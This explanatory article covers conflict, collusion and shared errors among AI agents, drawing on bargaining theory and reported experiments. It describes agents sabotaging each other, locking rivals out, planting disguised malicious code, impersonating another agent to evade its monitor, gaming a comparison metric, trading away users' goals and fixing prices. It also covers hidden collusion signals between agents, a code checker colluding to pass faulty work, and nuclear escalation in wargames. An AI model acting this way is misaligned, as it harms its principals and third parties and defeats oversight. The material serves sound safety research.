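# Conflict, collusion and shared errors among AI agents

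## What the three failures are

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as searching the web, running code or placing an order, whereas a chatbot only answers. Companies and private users now run many agents, which have begun to interact in markets, office networks and software projects. A group of agents can do harm even when each one works as designed. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals get in each other's way until all of them are worse off. Collusion occurs when agents with shared interests cooperate at the expense of someone outside the group. Shared errors occur when agents that run on the same underlying model make the same mistake on the same case, so five of them can offer little more protection than one.

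### Agents, models and principals

The agents in current research are built around a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the software around the model as a loop in which the model produces a plan, the software carries out the next action, and the result goes back to the model as new input.

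An agent's base model is the trained model it runs on. After training, the model is essentially a large file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can run as many copies as their hardware allows. Each running copy is an instance. An instance's context is the material it has in front of it when it acts, such as instructions, messages, files and its own earlier steps. Apart from some randomness in how a model picks its words, two instances of the same base model with the same settings and tools differ only in their contexts. This difference alone can make one a buyer's agent and the other a seller's.

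Training a frontier model is so expensive that few developers do it, and those that do can spread the cost over millions of instances, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Thousands of agents that serve unconnected people may therefore run on the same base model. A population in which most decisions depend on the same model, or on very similar ones, is called a monoculture.

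An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A firm that runs ten agents for its accounts department is the principal of all ten, while the agents in an online marketplace act for many different buyers and sellers. According to the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted, firms in mid-2026 had many agents but seldom linked them on purpose. The main exception was coding tools, which start several worker agents in parallel on parts of one job. Agents of different people could still encounter each other through shared documents, calendars and code, and customers' agents had started using services that companies had designed for humans.

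### The prisoner's dilemma, read twice

The prisoner's dilemma shows the difference between conflict and collusion. It comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two agents each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Each then receives a payoff, a number for how well the outcome serves its goal. An agent "prefers" one outcome to another if its payoff is higher, whether or not it has feelings about them. The table lists agent A's payoff first.

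| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets more by defecting in either case, and because the table is symmetrical, the same is true for B. So both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

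Mutual defection is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. An agent that switched to cooperation by itself would get 0 instead of 1. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting. One way to reach cooperation is a commitment, a promise or threat that others can rely on because the agent making it cannot or will not go back on it. If A could bind itself to cooperate exactly when B does, B would get 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it would cooperate.

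Now suppose A and B draw water from one reservoir for two different companies. Cooperating means drawing moderately, and defecting means taking as much as the pumps allow. If both defect, the reservoir runs down and each company gets 1 instead of the 3 it could have had. This failure is called conflict, because the agents failed to cooperate when both companies wanted them to.

The same payoffs can describe the pricing agents of two rival shops. Cooperating now means keeping the price high, and defecting means undercutting the other shop. The best joint result for the shops is again 3 each, but the table leaves out the buyers. If every point the shops earn comes from the buyers, the buyers lose 6 when both agents keep the price high and 2 when both undercut. Mutual defection, which ruined the reservoir, is the better outcome for people here, and mutual cooperation is collusion. We can't distinguish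 the two failures from the payoffs alone, because conflict is a failure to cooperate when people wanted cooperation, and collusion is cooperation that people did not want.

Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that all of them would prefer, and do damage in the process. Hammond and colleagues define it more broadly, as any outcome off the Pareto frontier when goals partly overlap. An outcome is on that frontier if no agent can gain from a change without another losing. Mutual defection is off the frontier because both agents would gain by moving to 3 and 3. The lopsided outcome of 5 against 0 is on it, because any change would leave the winner worse off, so one agent exploiting another is not conflict in this sense. Nor is a lost game of chess, since one side's gain always equals the other's loss and no outcome is better for both. The definition does not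 require hostility either, so two agents that drain a reservoir are in conflict even if neither has any information about the other.

Collusion occurs when agents that were meant to compete or act separately cooperate instead, harming a third party or violating their instructions. It is explicit when the agents state an agreement, and tacit when each agent only observes and responds to the others' moves. Reid and colleagues add steganographic collusion, in which agents hide signals in their word choice, bid sizes or the timing of their actions. Hammond and colleagues note that older criteria for collusion fit AI systems poorly. It is hard to ascribe intent to a simple trading algorithm, and laws written for human cartels may not cover it.

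Markets are the standard setting for collusion, but it can arise elsewhere. For example, a company may have one agent write code and another check it. If both score well whenever a task is marked as finished, both gain when the checker passes faulty work. Neither gains by defecting against the other, so the dilemma in the table does not arise, but the company still does not want them to cooperate in this way. Hammond and colleagues consider such cases especially serious because many proposals for keeping advanced AI safe use one AI system to oversee another, and these proposals depend on the two not colluding.

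### Errors that need no game

Shared errors are mistakes that several agents make on the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent. They can occur even when the agents never exchange a message and none of them gains or loses from what the others do.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues illustrate the point with an invented bank in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). Five agents guard the bank against fraud. One monitors transactions, and the others analyse patterns, score risks, check compliance and raise alerts. All five are variants of one base model. Fraudsters find wording that the base model consistently misreads, and all five agents let the fraud through. The system then reports high confidence that the transactions are genuine, because every agent agrees.

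Suppose that each of the five agents misses one fraud in ten, and that the bank stops a payment if any of them objects. If the agents err independently, the probability that all five miss the same fraud is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they err on exactly the same cases, it is 1 in 10. A test of any single agent would give the same result in both cases.

Two measures describe where a real group lies between these extremes. Error correlation measures how much two agents err on the same cases. Its maximum is 1, and a value of 0 means their errors have no linear relation. The effective number of agents is the number of independent agents that would be as informative as the group. For five agents that always err together, it is 1.

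### What belongs under miscoordination

Agents can also fail together when they have the same goal. This is called miscoordination, and Hammond and colleagues illustrate it with a driving experiment. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on the American convention of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. A third model described traffic scenes to the two, which then chose their manoeuvres. Although both had the same goal of letting the vehicle pass, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

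Two agents have a common goal only if their goals are identical, meaning that they win or lose the prize as a team. If each wants the same prize for itself, their goals are symmetrical and they are rivals. The driving case is also distinct from shared errors, because a difference between the models caused it. If both cars had run on the same specialised copy, they would have pulled to the same side.

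Separating miscoordination from the other two failures is useful because Hammond and colleagues expect it to shrink as agents become better at communicating and at predicting one another. They do not expect this of conflict and collusion, where the agents' goals are at odds with the outcome people want and more capable agents may make matters worse.

### Two ways of sorting the failures

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate or compete, and by whether the agents' goals are identical, partly overlapping or completely opposed. When people want cooperation, a failure to cooperate is called miscoordination if the agents' goals are identical and conflict if their goals partly overlap. Completely opposed goals are excluded here because the agents have nothing to gain jointly from cooperating. When people want the agents to compete and the agents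 cooperate instead, the failure is called collusion.

This grid leaves out shared errors because it classifies only agents that competently pursue their goals. Failures caused by incompetence or vulnerability are covered in a separate list of seven "risk factors", the mechanisms that produce the main failures. Correlated failures appear there under network effects, the ways a whole network behaves differently from its parts. The reasoning is that if most agents depend on a few models, a flaw in one of those models reaches everything derived from it at once.

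The 2025 report from Australia's Gradient Institute, by Reid and colleagues, nearly reverses the emphasis. It lists "monoculture collapse" as one of six failure modes, alongside others such as errors that cascade from agent to agent and agents that conform to a mistaken majority. Conflict, collusion and miscoordination share a single heading, "mixed motive dynamics". This is largely because the report is for organisations that control every agent in their system, where rival principals rarely clash and the usual concern is unreliable agents. The report describes the agents in most of its six modes as failing "incompetently".

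A year later, the institute had changed its classification. In the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues list model monoculture as a risk factor, which they define as a condition that makes failure more likely but is not itself a failure. It can lead to failures such as "false consensus", in which agents agree on a wrong conclusion and the system treats their agreement as confirmation. Because the 2026 report also covers agents of different organisations, it adds separate entries for algorithmic collusion and the ruin of shared resources.

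The distinction between sharing a model and sharing errors matters because a bank has to check for them in different ways. It can count how many of its agents run on one model before anything goes wrong, and can reduce that number by buying a second model. To find shared errors, it needs cases with known answers and a way to catch mistakes that every agent has missed. Either can also occur without the other. Five copies of a good model may all be right about every transaction they see, and agents on different base models may still make the same errors because, as Reid and colleagues observed in 2025, those models often share training data and design.

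The choice matters most for any claim that the three failures have common causes. If similarity between models is both one of the failures and a cause of all three, part of the claim is true by definition. The claim becomes testable if "monoculture" means the similarity and "shared errors" means the failure, alongside conflict and collusion.

### Two meanings of "aligned"

Writers on AI use the word "aligned" for two different relations. An agent is aligned with its principal if it acts according to that principal's values and preferences. This is the usual meaning in AI safety, and Hammond and colleagues call it the "thin" interpretation because it doesn't require those values and preferences to be good. Two agents have aligned incentives if each gains when the other gains, whether or not either does what people want.

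The coding agent and its lenient checker have incentives that are aligned with each other but not with the company that runs them. Hammond and colleagues call such agents "jointly misaligned". The pricing agents also gain by cooperating, yet each may be doing what its owner asked, which was to earn as much as possible. Reid and colleagues note that the organisation behind a colluding agent typically benefits, while consumers and the market are harmed. Aligning the agents better with their owners would not help the buyers. The five fraud detectors may be aligned with each other and with their owner and still miss the fraud.

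In a conflict, every agent can be fully aligned with its principal. Each agent at the reservoir serves its company faithfully, and the damage comes from the companies' diverging interests. For this reason, Hammond and colleagues argue that alignment is not enough for safety once several agents interact. They concede that faithful agents can do little to improve the result if their principals are bitterly at odds. But they judge that pure opposition is fairly rare in the real world and that conflicts between well-meaning parties are common.

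## Why agents with opposed goals fight when a bargain would suit both

Fighting is puzzling when both sides prefer peace, because it destroys part of what they could have shared. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) posed this puzzle for states. Both sides know before a war that they will lose something by fighting. A settlement that gave each side what it could expect to win by fighting, without those losses, would leave both better off. An explanation of war between rational states therefore has to show what keeps them from such a settlement. Showing that each side expects to gain more than it will lose is not enough, since each might gain still more by settling.

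*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) applies this analysis to AI systems powerful enough to change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It is a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that works to prevent suffering on a very large scale. Much of the analysis also applies to less powerful agents, such as those that negotiate for two companies.

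### The bargaining range

Suppose two companies share a computing cluster that has 100 free hours this week, and each company's agent wants all of them. The agents can agree on a split, or they can fight by flooding the queue with jobs until one gives up and the other gets all 100 hours. Each agent has a 0.5 probability of winning, and each company loses the equivalent of 15 hours to failed jobs and repairs. An agent that fights therefore expects 0.5 × 100 − 15 = 35 hours. Any split that gives one agent between 35 and 65 hours is better for both than fighting. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. In his example, the two sides contest $100 and a fight costs each of them $20, so the range is $30 to $70.

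For the general case, let the stake be 1, let p be the probability that agent A wins, and let c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> be the two sides' costs as fractions of the stake. Fighting is worth p − c<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − p − c<sub>B</sub> to B. If A's share is x, both prefer the split to a fight whenever

p − c<sub>A</sub> < x < p + c<sub>B</sub>.

The width of this range is c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>, the total that A and B give up by fighting. If one agent is stronger, the range shifts but does not close. If A would win four fights out of five, the range in the example runs from 65 to 95 hours for A, and B is still better off accepting a small share than fighting.

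The result depends on three assumptions. There is one true probability of winning, even if the two sides estimate it differently. The stake can be divided in any proportion. Neither side likes gambling for its own sake, so each values a certain 50 hours at least as much as a coin toss for 100.

Estimates can close the range even when the true odds would leave it open. Suppose each agent acts on an estimate that it will win with probability 0.7. Each then expects 0.7 × 100 − 15 = 55 hours from a fight and refuses anything less. Together they demand 110 hours, and there are only 100. If A puts its own chance at p and B puts its own chance at r, a split acceptable to both exists only when

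p + r − 1 < c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>.

The left side, which measures the two agents' joint overconfidence, is 0.4 here, and the right side is only 0.3. Software agents can often fight without losing much, and then even slight joint overconfidence can prevent a bargain. If each side lost only 2 hours by fighting, estimates of 0.53 on both sides would be enough to rule out every split. Each such fight would do little damage, but there could be many of them.

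### Conflict and ordinary competition

Two agents that bid for the same contract also want incompatible things, and one of them gets nothing. This is ordinary competition as long as no other outcome would have been better for everyone involved, including the buyer. When one shop undercuts another, customers keep the money that the sellers lose, but nobody benefits from the 30 hours that the two agents waste fighting over the cluster. A useful test is whether the contest destroys something that an agreement could have saved without making anyone worse off, including third parties.

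Some cases fall in between. Hammond and colleagues imagine AI assistants that reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that their users can decide later and cancel the rest. Each assistant competes for tables on behalf of its user, as people do now. But if every assistant does this, restaurants hold tables for guests who never come and turn away diners they could have seated.

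### Private information and bluffing

If two agents each expect to win with probability 0.7, at least one of them is wrong. Fearon follows the game theorist John Harsanyi in holding that fully rational agents with the same information would reach the same estimate. Such agents can keep disagreeing only if at least one has private information, such as facts about its own strength that the other lacks. Private information alone doesn't explain the fight, because both sides would gain by sharing what they know and avoiding it. They fail to do so because each can get a better deal by misrepresenting its position.

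In the cluster example, suppose agent A makes one demand, which B can accept or fight. Both know that the odds are even and that A would lose 15 hours by fighting, whoever wins. Only B knows how much it would lose itself, either 5 or 35 hours, and A considers the two equally likely. If A demands 55 hours, B always accepts, because it could expect no more than 45 from a fight. If A demands 85, B accepts only if fighting would lose it 35 hours. Otherwise they fight, which is worth 35 hours to A. Demanding 85 therefore gets A an average of (85 + 35) / 2 = 60 hours, more than the 55 it could get for certain. So A demands 85, and they fight in half of all cases, although in every case there was a split that both preferred.

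A cannot learn how much a war would harm B just by asking. If B could reduce A's demand by claiming that the harm would be small, it would make that claim whether or not it was true. Fearon proves more generally that, as long as A does not choose its demand at random, talk alone changes neither the demand nor the risk of war. A signal is informative only if a weaker party would lose too much by imitating it. States send such signals by mobilising troops or publicly staking their reputation, but these steps can make war more likely.

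Sometimes a party can't reveal its strength even when doing so would bring a better offer. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a sound plan of attack. As Fearon points out, the Russians had no reason to believe mere claims about the quality of Japan's forces, and explaining the plan would have helped Russia defeat it.

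Software agents for different principals are in the same position whenever they negotiate. A buyer's agent has a highest price it will pay and a seller's agent has a lowest price it will accept, and an agent that reveals its limit can expect to trade at that price. Hammond and colleagues cite a classic result in economics that when each side's valuation of a good is private, no procedure can guarantee that every mutually beneficial sale takes place. Bluffing in a marketplace may lead only to a missed sale, but it can end in real damage when agents can disrupt each other's services. AI agents may also find it harder than people do to send honest signals because, as Clifton notes, they lack evolved signals such as visible anger.

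Fearon doubted that hidden strength fully explained war even between states. If it did, leaders whose opponent stood firm should often have lowered their estimate of their chances of winning, and he knew of no clear instance. He suspected that limits on reasoning might explain more of the disagreement about relative strength. Private information is also common, while war is rare. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to him, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a single war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the cluster example, too, whether a fight breaks out depends only on which of two costs B happens to have, so someone investigating one such fight might find no faulty agent.

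### Promises that nobody can enforce

Agents that know everything about each other may still fight because neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest case. Fearon describes three situations in which this problem can lead to war, and each has a counterpart in software.

One cause is an advantage in striking first. Suppose the agent that floods the queue first wins with probability 0.7, and both agents know it. A will keep the peace only if it gets at least the 0.7 × 100 − 15 = 55 hours it could expect from a surprise attack, and the same is true of B. Their demands again add up to 110, though this time they agree about the odds. In general, no split is safe from attack if A's chance of winning when it strikes first exceeds its chance when it strikes second by more than c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>. Both agents would still prefer an even split to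 a fight, but an agent that keeps to the split risks being attacked first. Even repeated dealings don't solve this if the loser is permanently excluded. Fearon thought that this advantage seldom caused wars by itself and more often narrowed the range of bargains both sides would accept, which made the other causes more dangerous. It may matter more for software, where an agent can lock a file or revoke another's access before any person notices.

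Shifting power creates the same difficulty over time. Suppose agents A and B have 100 hours to divide this week and 100 next week, and a fight this week would settle both. A wins with probability 0.2 now, but its company is about to give it a better model, which will raise this to 0.8. If B waits, A can demand 95 of next week's hours, because B could expect only 0.2 × 100 − 15 = 5 from fighting then. Even if A gives up all 100 hours this week, B ends up with 105. B can expect 0.8 × 200 − 15 = 145 from fighting now.

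Both agents would do better if B took 150 of the 200 hours and A took 50, which is twice the 25 that A can expect from the fight. But A would have no reason to honour the deal next week, so B fights. In Fearon's account, a declining power like B fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, rather than a later attack. The rising side can sometimes prevent the fight by giving away part of its new strength in advance, as European powers did when they allowed one another "compensation" for conquests.

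The third situation arises when the disputed thing is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin apparently thought he needed to defend Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. An agent might likewise refuse a rival access to a customer database, even if the rival offers more than the data are worth today, because access would strengthen the rival in every later negotiation.

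All three depend on what political scientists call anarchy, the absence of an authority that can enforce agreements. Companies are less exposed to it than states because they have contracts and courts. In the cluster example, the administrator could reserve next week's hours for B. This protection is weaker for agents that act without close supervision. Hammond and colleagues observe that the law on AI agents' contractual obligations and on liability for the harm they cause is still underdeveloped.

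### Indivisible stakes

Two agents may want the same web address, which only one company can own. If only two outcomes are possible, there may be none that both agents prefer to fighting. Fearon accepted that indivisible stakes could cause war but thought this a weak explanation, because parties can usually pay each other, link the dispute to another issue, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses apparently avoided feuds by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

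Clifton describes a version of the lottery, taken from work by the political scientist Robert Powell, in which both sides trust a simulator that estimates who would win a fight. They run the simulation once and give the prize to the simulated winner. If the web address is worth 100 and the other numbers are as before, each side can expect 50 from the simulation but only 35 from a real fight.

Once the draw is over, however, the loser has nothing and could still expect 35 from a fight, so it has no reason to concede unless something binds it to the result. This is why Powell (2006) treats indivisible stakes as a commitment problem and not as a separate cause of fighting. Software agents are well placed to draw lots and transfer money if their principals have authorised them to, but making the loser accept the result remains hard.

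### Threats and extortion

A threat can start a conflict even where there was nothing to divide. Suppose one agent threatens to knock another's service offline unless it pays. Clifton represents such a case with the payoffs below, with the target's payoff first.

| | Threatener threatens | Threatener does not threaten |
|---|---|---|
| **Target gives in** | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Target refuses** | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

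If the target gives in, it transfers 5 points to the threatener. This is extortion, but it is not conflict in the sense used here, because no other outcome in the table is better for both. Conflict occurs when the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, which leaves both worse off than if the threatener had made no threat.

A purely rational threatener would seem to have no reason to carry out its threat after the target refuses, because attacking would only leave it worse off. The target can therefore ignore the threat, and a threatener that foresees this won't make one. Clifton describes several ways this reasoning can fail. A threatener may want a reputation for keeping its word. It may have picked up human habits in training, and people often punish an unfair offer even when doing so hurts them too. Or it may have committed itself in advance to carrying out the threat.

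Software can easily commit itself to a threat. An agent can start a program that will launch the attack at midnight unless a payment arrives, and then delete its own ability to stop it. The target now does better to pay and lose 5 than to refuse and lose 10. But the target can use the same method. If it has already made itself unable to pay, and the threatener knows this, a threat can only leave the threatener 2 worse off. Each side therefore wants to bind itself before the other does, which Clifton calls a commitment race. The danger is that both do so at about the same time, before either learns that the other has.

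The agenda models this danger as the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If they crash, each gets −10. In one equilibrium, each driver keeps going with probability 0.1, so they crash in one encounter out of 100 on average.

Some proposals are meant to make threats less destructive. Two agents could each commit to carry out a threat only if the other rejects a particular split, although this fails if they have different splits in mind. Another proposal is to give an agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that it defends as if it mattered. If this goal is slightly easier to threaten than the agent's real goal, a rational threatener will target it instead, and carrying out the threat hurts nobody. This works only if the threatener believes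 the agent will respond to such threats, and if the surrogate goal doesn't lead to many more threats.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that a very capable AI might change its own goals to threaten more convincingly or to resist blackmail. Such changes would be useful only if other agents could observe at least part of the AI's goals.

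### Would more intelligent agents always find the deal?

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton) examines whether these problems would disappear with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. The essay is part of the series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022). The case for optimism rests more on abilities that people lack than on cleverness. An AI could let a rival inspect a copy of it. Two AIs could also build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, an arrangement known as a value handshake.

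The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how mutual inspection can solve the prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before choosing. Clifton reproduces the simplest solution, a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, two players that submit this program get 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the first player gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching alone, so cooperation is now an equilibrium, which Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for both players to submit programs that always defect.

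Proof of hidden facts can help in a similar way. Suppose agent B in the cluster can prove what a fight would cost it. If the cost is 5, B will prove it, so that A demands only 55 hours. If B offers no proof, A can infer that the cost is 35 and demand 85. B accepts in both cases, so there is no fight. This argument, which economists call unravelling, fails when the proof would also expose a weakness, as Japan's plan of attack would have done in 1904. Clifton describes how agents could get around this by letting copies of themselves inspect each other in isolation and pass back only what the bargain requires. If agents can disclose information on condition that the other side commits not to misuse it, there is always an equilibrium without waste.

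These methods depend on what agents can verify and enforce, and greater intelligence does not automatically let them verify or enforce more. Hammond and colleagues argue that when agents have private information, bargaining fails because of their incentives, so general progress in AI may not solve the problem. They compare advanced AI systems to adults, who can often stop children from fighting but still fight among themselves. A more intelligent agent may estimate its chances better and think of more possible deals, but it may also bluff better, and its rival has just as much reason to distrust what it says.

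Inspection is also harder in practice than in the model. Clifton describes two robots that play the prisoner's dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's program, but neither can be sure that the program controls the button. For agents built on language models, inspecting the base model is not enough, because the principal's instructions are in the agent's context. An agent that compared only the models would cooperate with an instance of its own model whose principal had told it to defect. If it also read the other agent's context, it would learn the price limits that the other principal wants to keep secret.

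Clifton gives several reasons why even capable AGI systems might fail to use such methods. An agent that paused to build a more transparent successor might fall behind its rivals. Systems might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect one another or redesign themselves. Some systems may also be so complex that others can learn how willing they are to fight only by running resource-intensive simulations of them. The first two reasons apply mainly to a period of transition, so earlier systems might fail to use these methods even if optimists are right about fully mature ones.

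Intelligence does not determine what an agent wants, either. Suppose each agent at the cluster counts every hour its rival gets as a loss of half an hour to itself. A fight leaves each side with 35 hours on average, so it is worth 35 − 17.5 = 17.5 to each. A share of x hours is worth x − 0.5 × (100 − x), so an agent needs at least 45 hours to accept a split. The range of shares that both would accept shrinks from 35–65 to 45–55, and smaller errors can start a fight. Clifton warns that training could produce such spite if it rewards agents for doing better than their opponents instead of for doing well.

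A greater ability to commit does not always help. In the cluster dispute, where A was about to grow stronger, a binding promise in the first week about the second week's hours would have prevented the fight. But the same ability makes threats more believable, and Clifton notes that it could lead agents to make more threats and raise the total damage. Openness can also do harm as well as good, because it can make aggressive commitments worthwhile. In a game of Chicken, throwing away the steering wheel helps a driver only if the other driver can see it. Even if every commitment were perfectly credible, two agents could still bind themselves to incompatible demands while each was uncertain what the other would do. As a safeguard, Clifton suggests that agents also commit to moving to a second bargaining procedure if their demands clash, and to a third if necessary. Both must make this commitment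 before they make their demands.

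## How AI agents have fought in experiments

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents with different instructions for the same piece of software fought over it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, based the experiment on behaviour it had seen among agents in real use.

### Three agents and one program

Each run used three instances of the same Claude model. Each instance had its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and could also work on a fourth one that held a backend, the part of a web service that runs on a server, written in Python. Anthropic told all three to move the backend to another programming language, but assigned each a different one, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, none knew that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and there were 120 runs for each model.

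With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to protect their own work and sabotage the others' work. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept finding and stopping rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. One agent planned to make its Rust version identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would not interfere with it.

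Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by outcome. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, for example by revoking their access. It ended in passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed to a settlement. The remaining runs ended without a resolution.

About 118 of 120 runs (98%) with Mythos 5, the most capable model in the experiment, ended in a truce. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours.

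The 98% describes how the runs ended, and some involved serious conflict before that. In some runs with the Mythos models, one agent first locked the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic notes that a more capable model can take forceful action more quickly and is not necessarily better at coordinating. On a live service, a lockout could do damage long before access is restored.

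### Misread motives

The agents did not know why the others were interfering. This is simpler than the private information in bargaining theory, which usually concerns strength or the cost of a fight. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They then apologised in text files or in the notes attached to code changes, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the others' goals and kept escalating.

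This suggests, but doesn't prove, that misread motives kept the fights going. Newer models may understand their rivals better and, for unrelated reasons, also be more willing to stop. A direct test would be to tell all three agents at the start that their instructions conflict and see whether they still fight. Some might, because an agent that could lock the others out had an advantage if it did so first. One Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the others' access and recognised that this might harm real colleagues, but it feared that otherwise an endless series of replacements would make the service unusable.

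In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter by comparing how well the program performed in each language and letting the winner keep the codebase. This contest is similar to the lottery that Clifton describes for prizes that cannot be divided. The weakness of such a lottery is that the loser has no reason to accept the result, yet in one run the Go and TypeScript agents conceded to the Rust agent although nothing forced them to.

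That contest was not entirely fair, because the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. It reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The settlement may also concern the agents' users, because two agents gave up what their users had asked for under a deal the agents had made among themselves.

### Copies of one model as opponents

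The three agents in each run shared a base model but still fought because their instructions set them against each other. A shared model can even make a fight worse. If it tends to interpret interference as hostility, all three agents are likely to do so, leaving none to calm the others.

The same reasoning applies to peace. Each Mythos 5 agent faced two others with the same inclination to settle, so we cannot tell from the 98% how it would fare against an agent from another developer. A LessWrong post, also titled *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, raises the question of whether the truces emerged by themselves or Anthropic had trained the model to cooperate. If it had, we have less reason to expect truces from the next capable model from another developer.

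### A flooded job queue

Agents can also ruin a shared resource without sabotaging anyone. In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system that could handle only limited traffic. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that submitted requests up to 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500.

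As in the reservoir problem, an agent that asked less often would only have lost its place to the others. It is harder to say how much capacity all these requests wasted, because that depends on how many jobs an orderly queue would have completed.

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how willing the model is to collaborate. In its repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could talk to each other but still all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. A channel that lets agents agree on fair use can also let them collude, and pricing agents in a separate experiment used one to fix minimum prices.

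### Simulated nuclear crises

Some experiments simulate military conflict, where the stakes are much higher. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues studied language models in wargames among invented countries. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models in that study escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

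In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers through a crisis. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games in total. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the rival's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the stated intention. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved. Occasionally a random accident made an action more severe than the one chosen, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

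In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The exception was the game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. A side reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice an accident pushed GPT-5.2 there from a lower level. No model ever chose any of the eight options that were concessions of some kind. When one side took a nuclear action, which could be anything from an alert to a strike, the other de-escalated 25% of the time.

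Announcements were of little use as reassurance. Claude did what it had announced in 84% of its low-level actions, but 70% of its mid-level actions were more aggressive than announced. Its rivals could see this record but failed to adjust.

The game's rules explain part of the violence. On each turn, the side that escalated further generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of 5 points won the game outright. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but territory decided the winner. One side's territorial gain was always the other's loss, so no deal over territory could benefit both. A model that made a concession moved closer to defeat and received nothing in return. The absence of concessions is therefore weak evidence of how these models would act where both sides could gain from a deal.

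Deadlines also appeared to matter. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. In one deadline game it held back for 18 turns, then chose a large tactical nuclear campaign on the last turn, which an accident turned into all-out war. A final turn removes the fear of later retaliation, and a losing side may have nothing left to protect. Payne suspects that training on human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute limit, though he concedes that this can't be proved from outside OpenAI. He also notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of the scenarios' other features.

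Games between copies of the same model had very different outcomes. The game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear alerts and posturing. These results show that sharing a base model did not guarantee either restraint or escalation, but each pairing played only one game, and the scenarios differed, so they cannot show that one model is more peaceful than another when playing a copy of itself.

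### Why another study found far less nuclear use

Jensen and colleagues asked eight models to recommend a course of action in written scenarios about nuclear policy. Each scenario was a single multiple-choice question, and every model answered every version five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the scenarios about escalation, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening nuclear force in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

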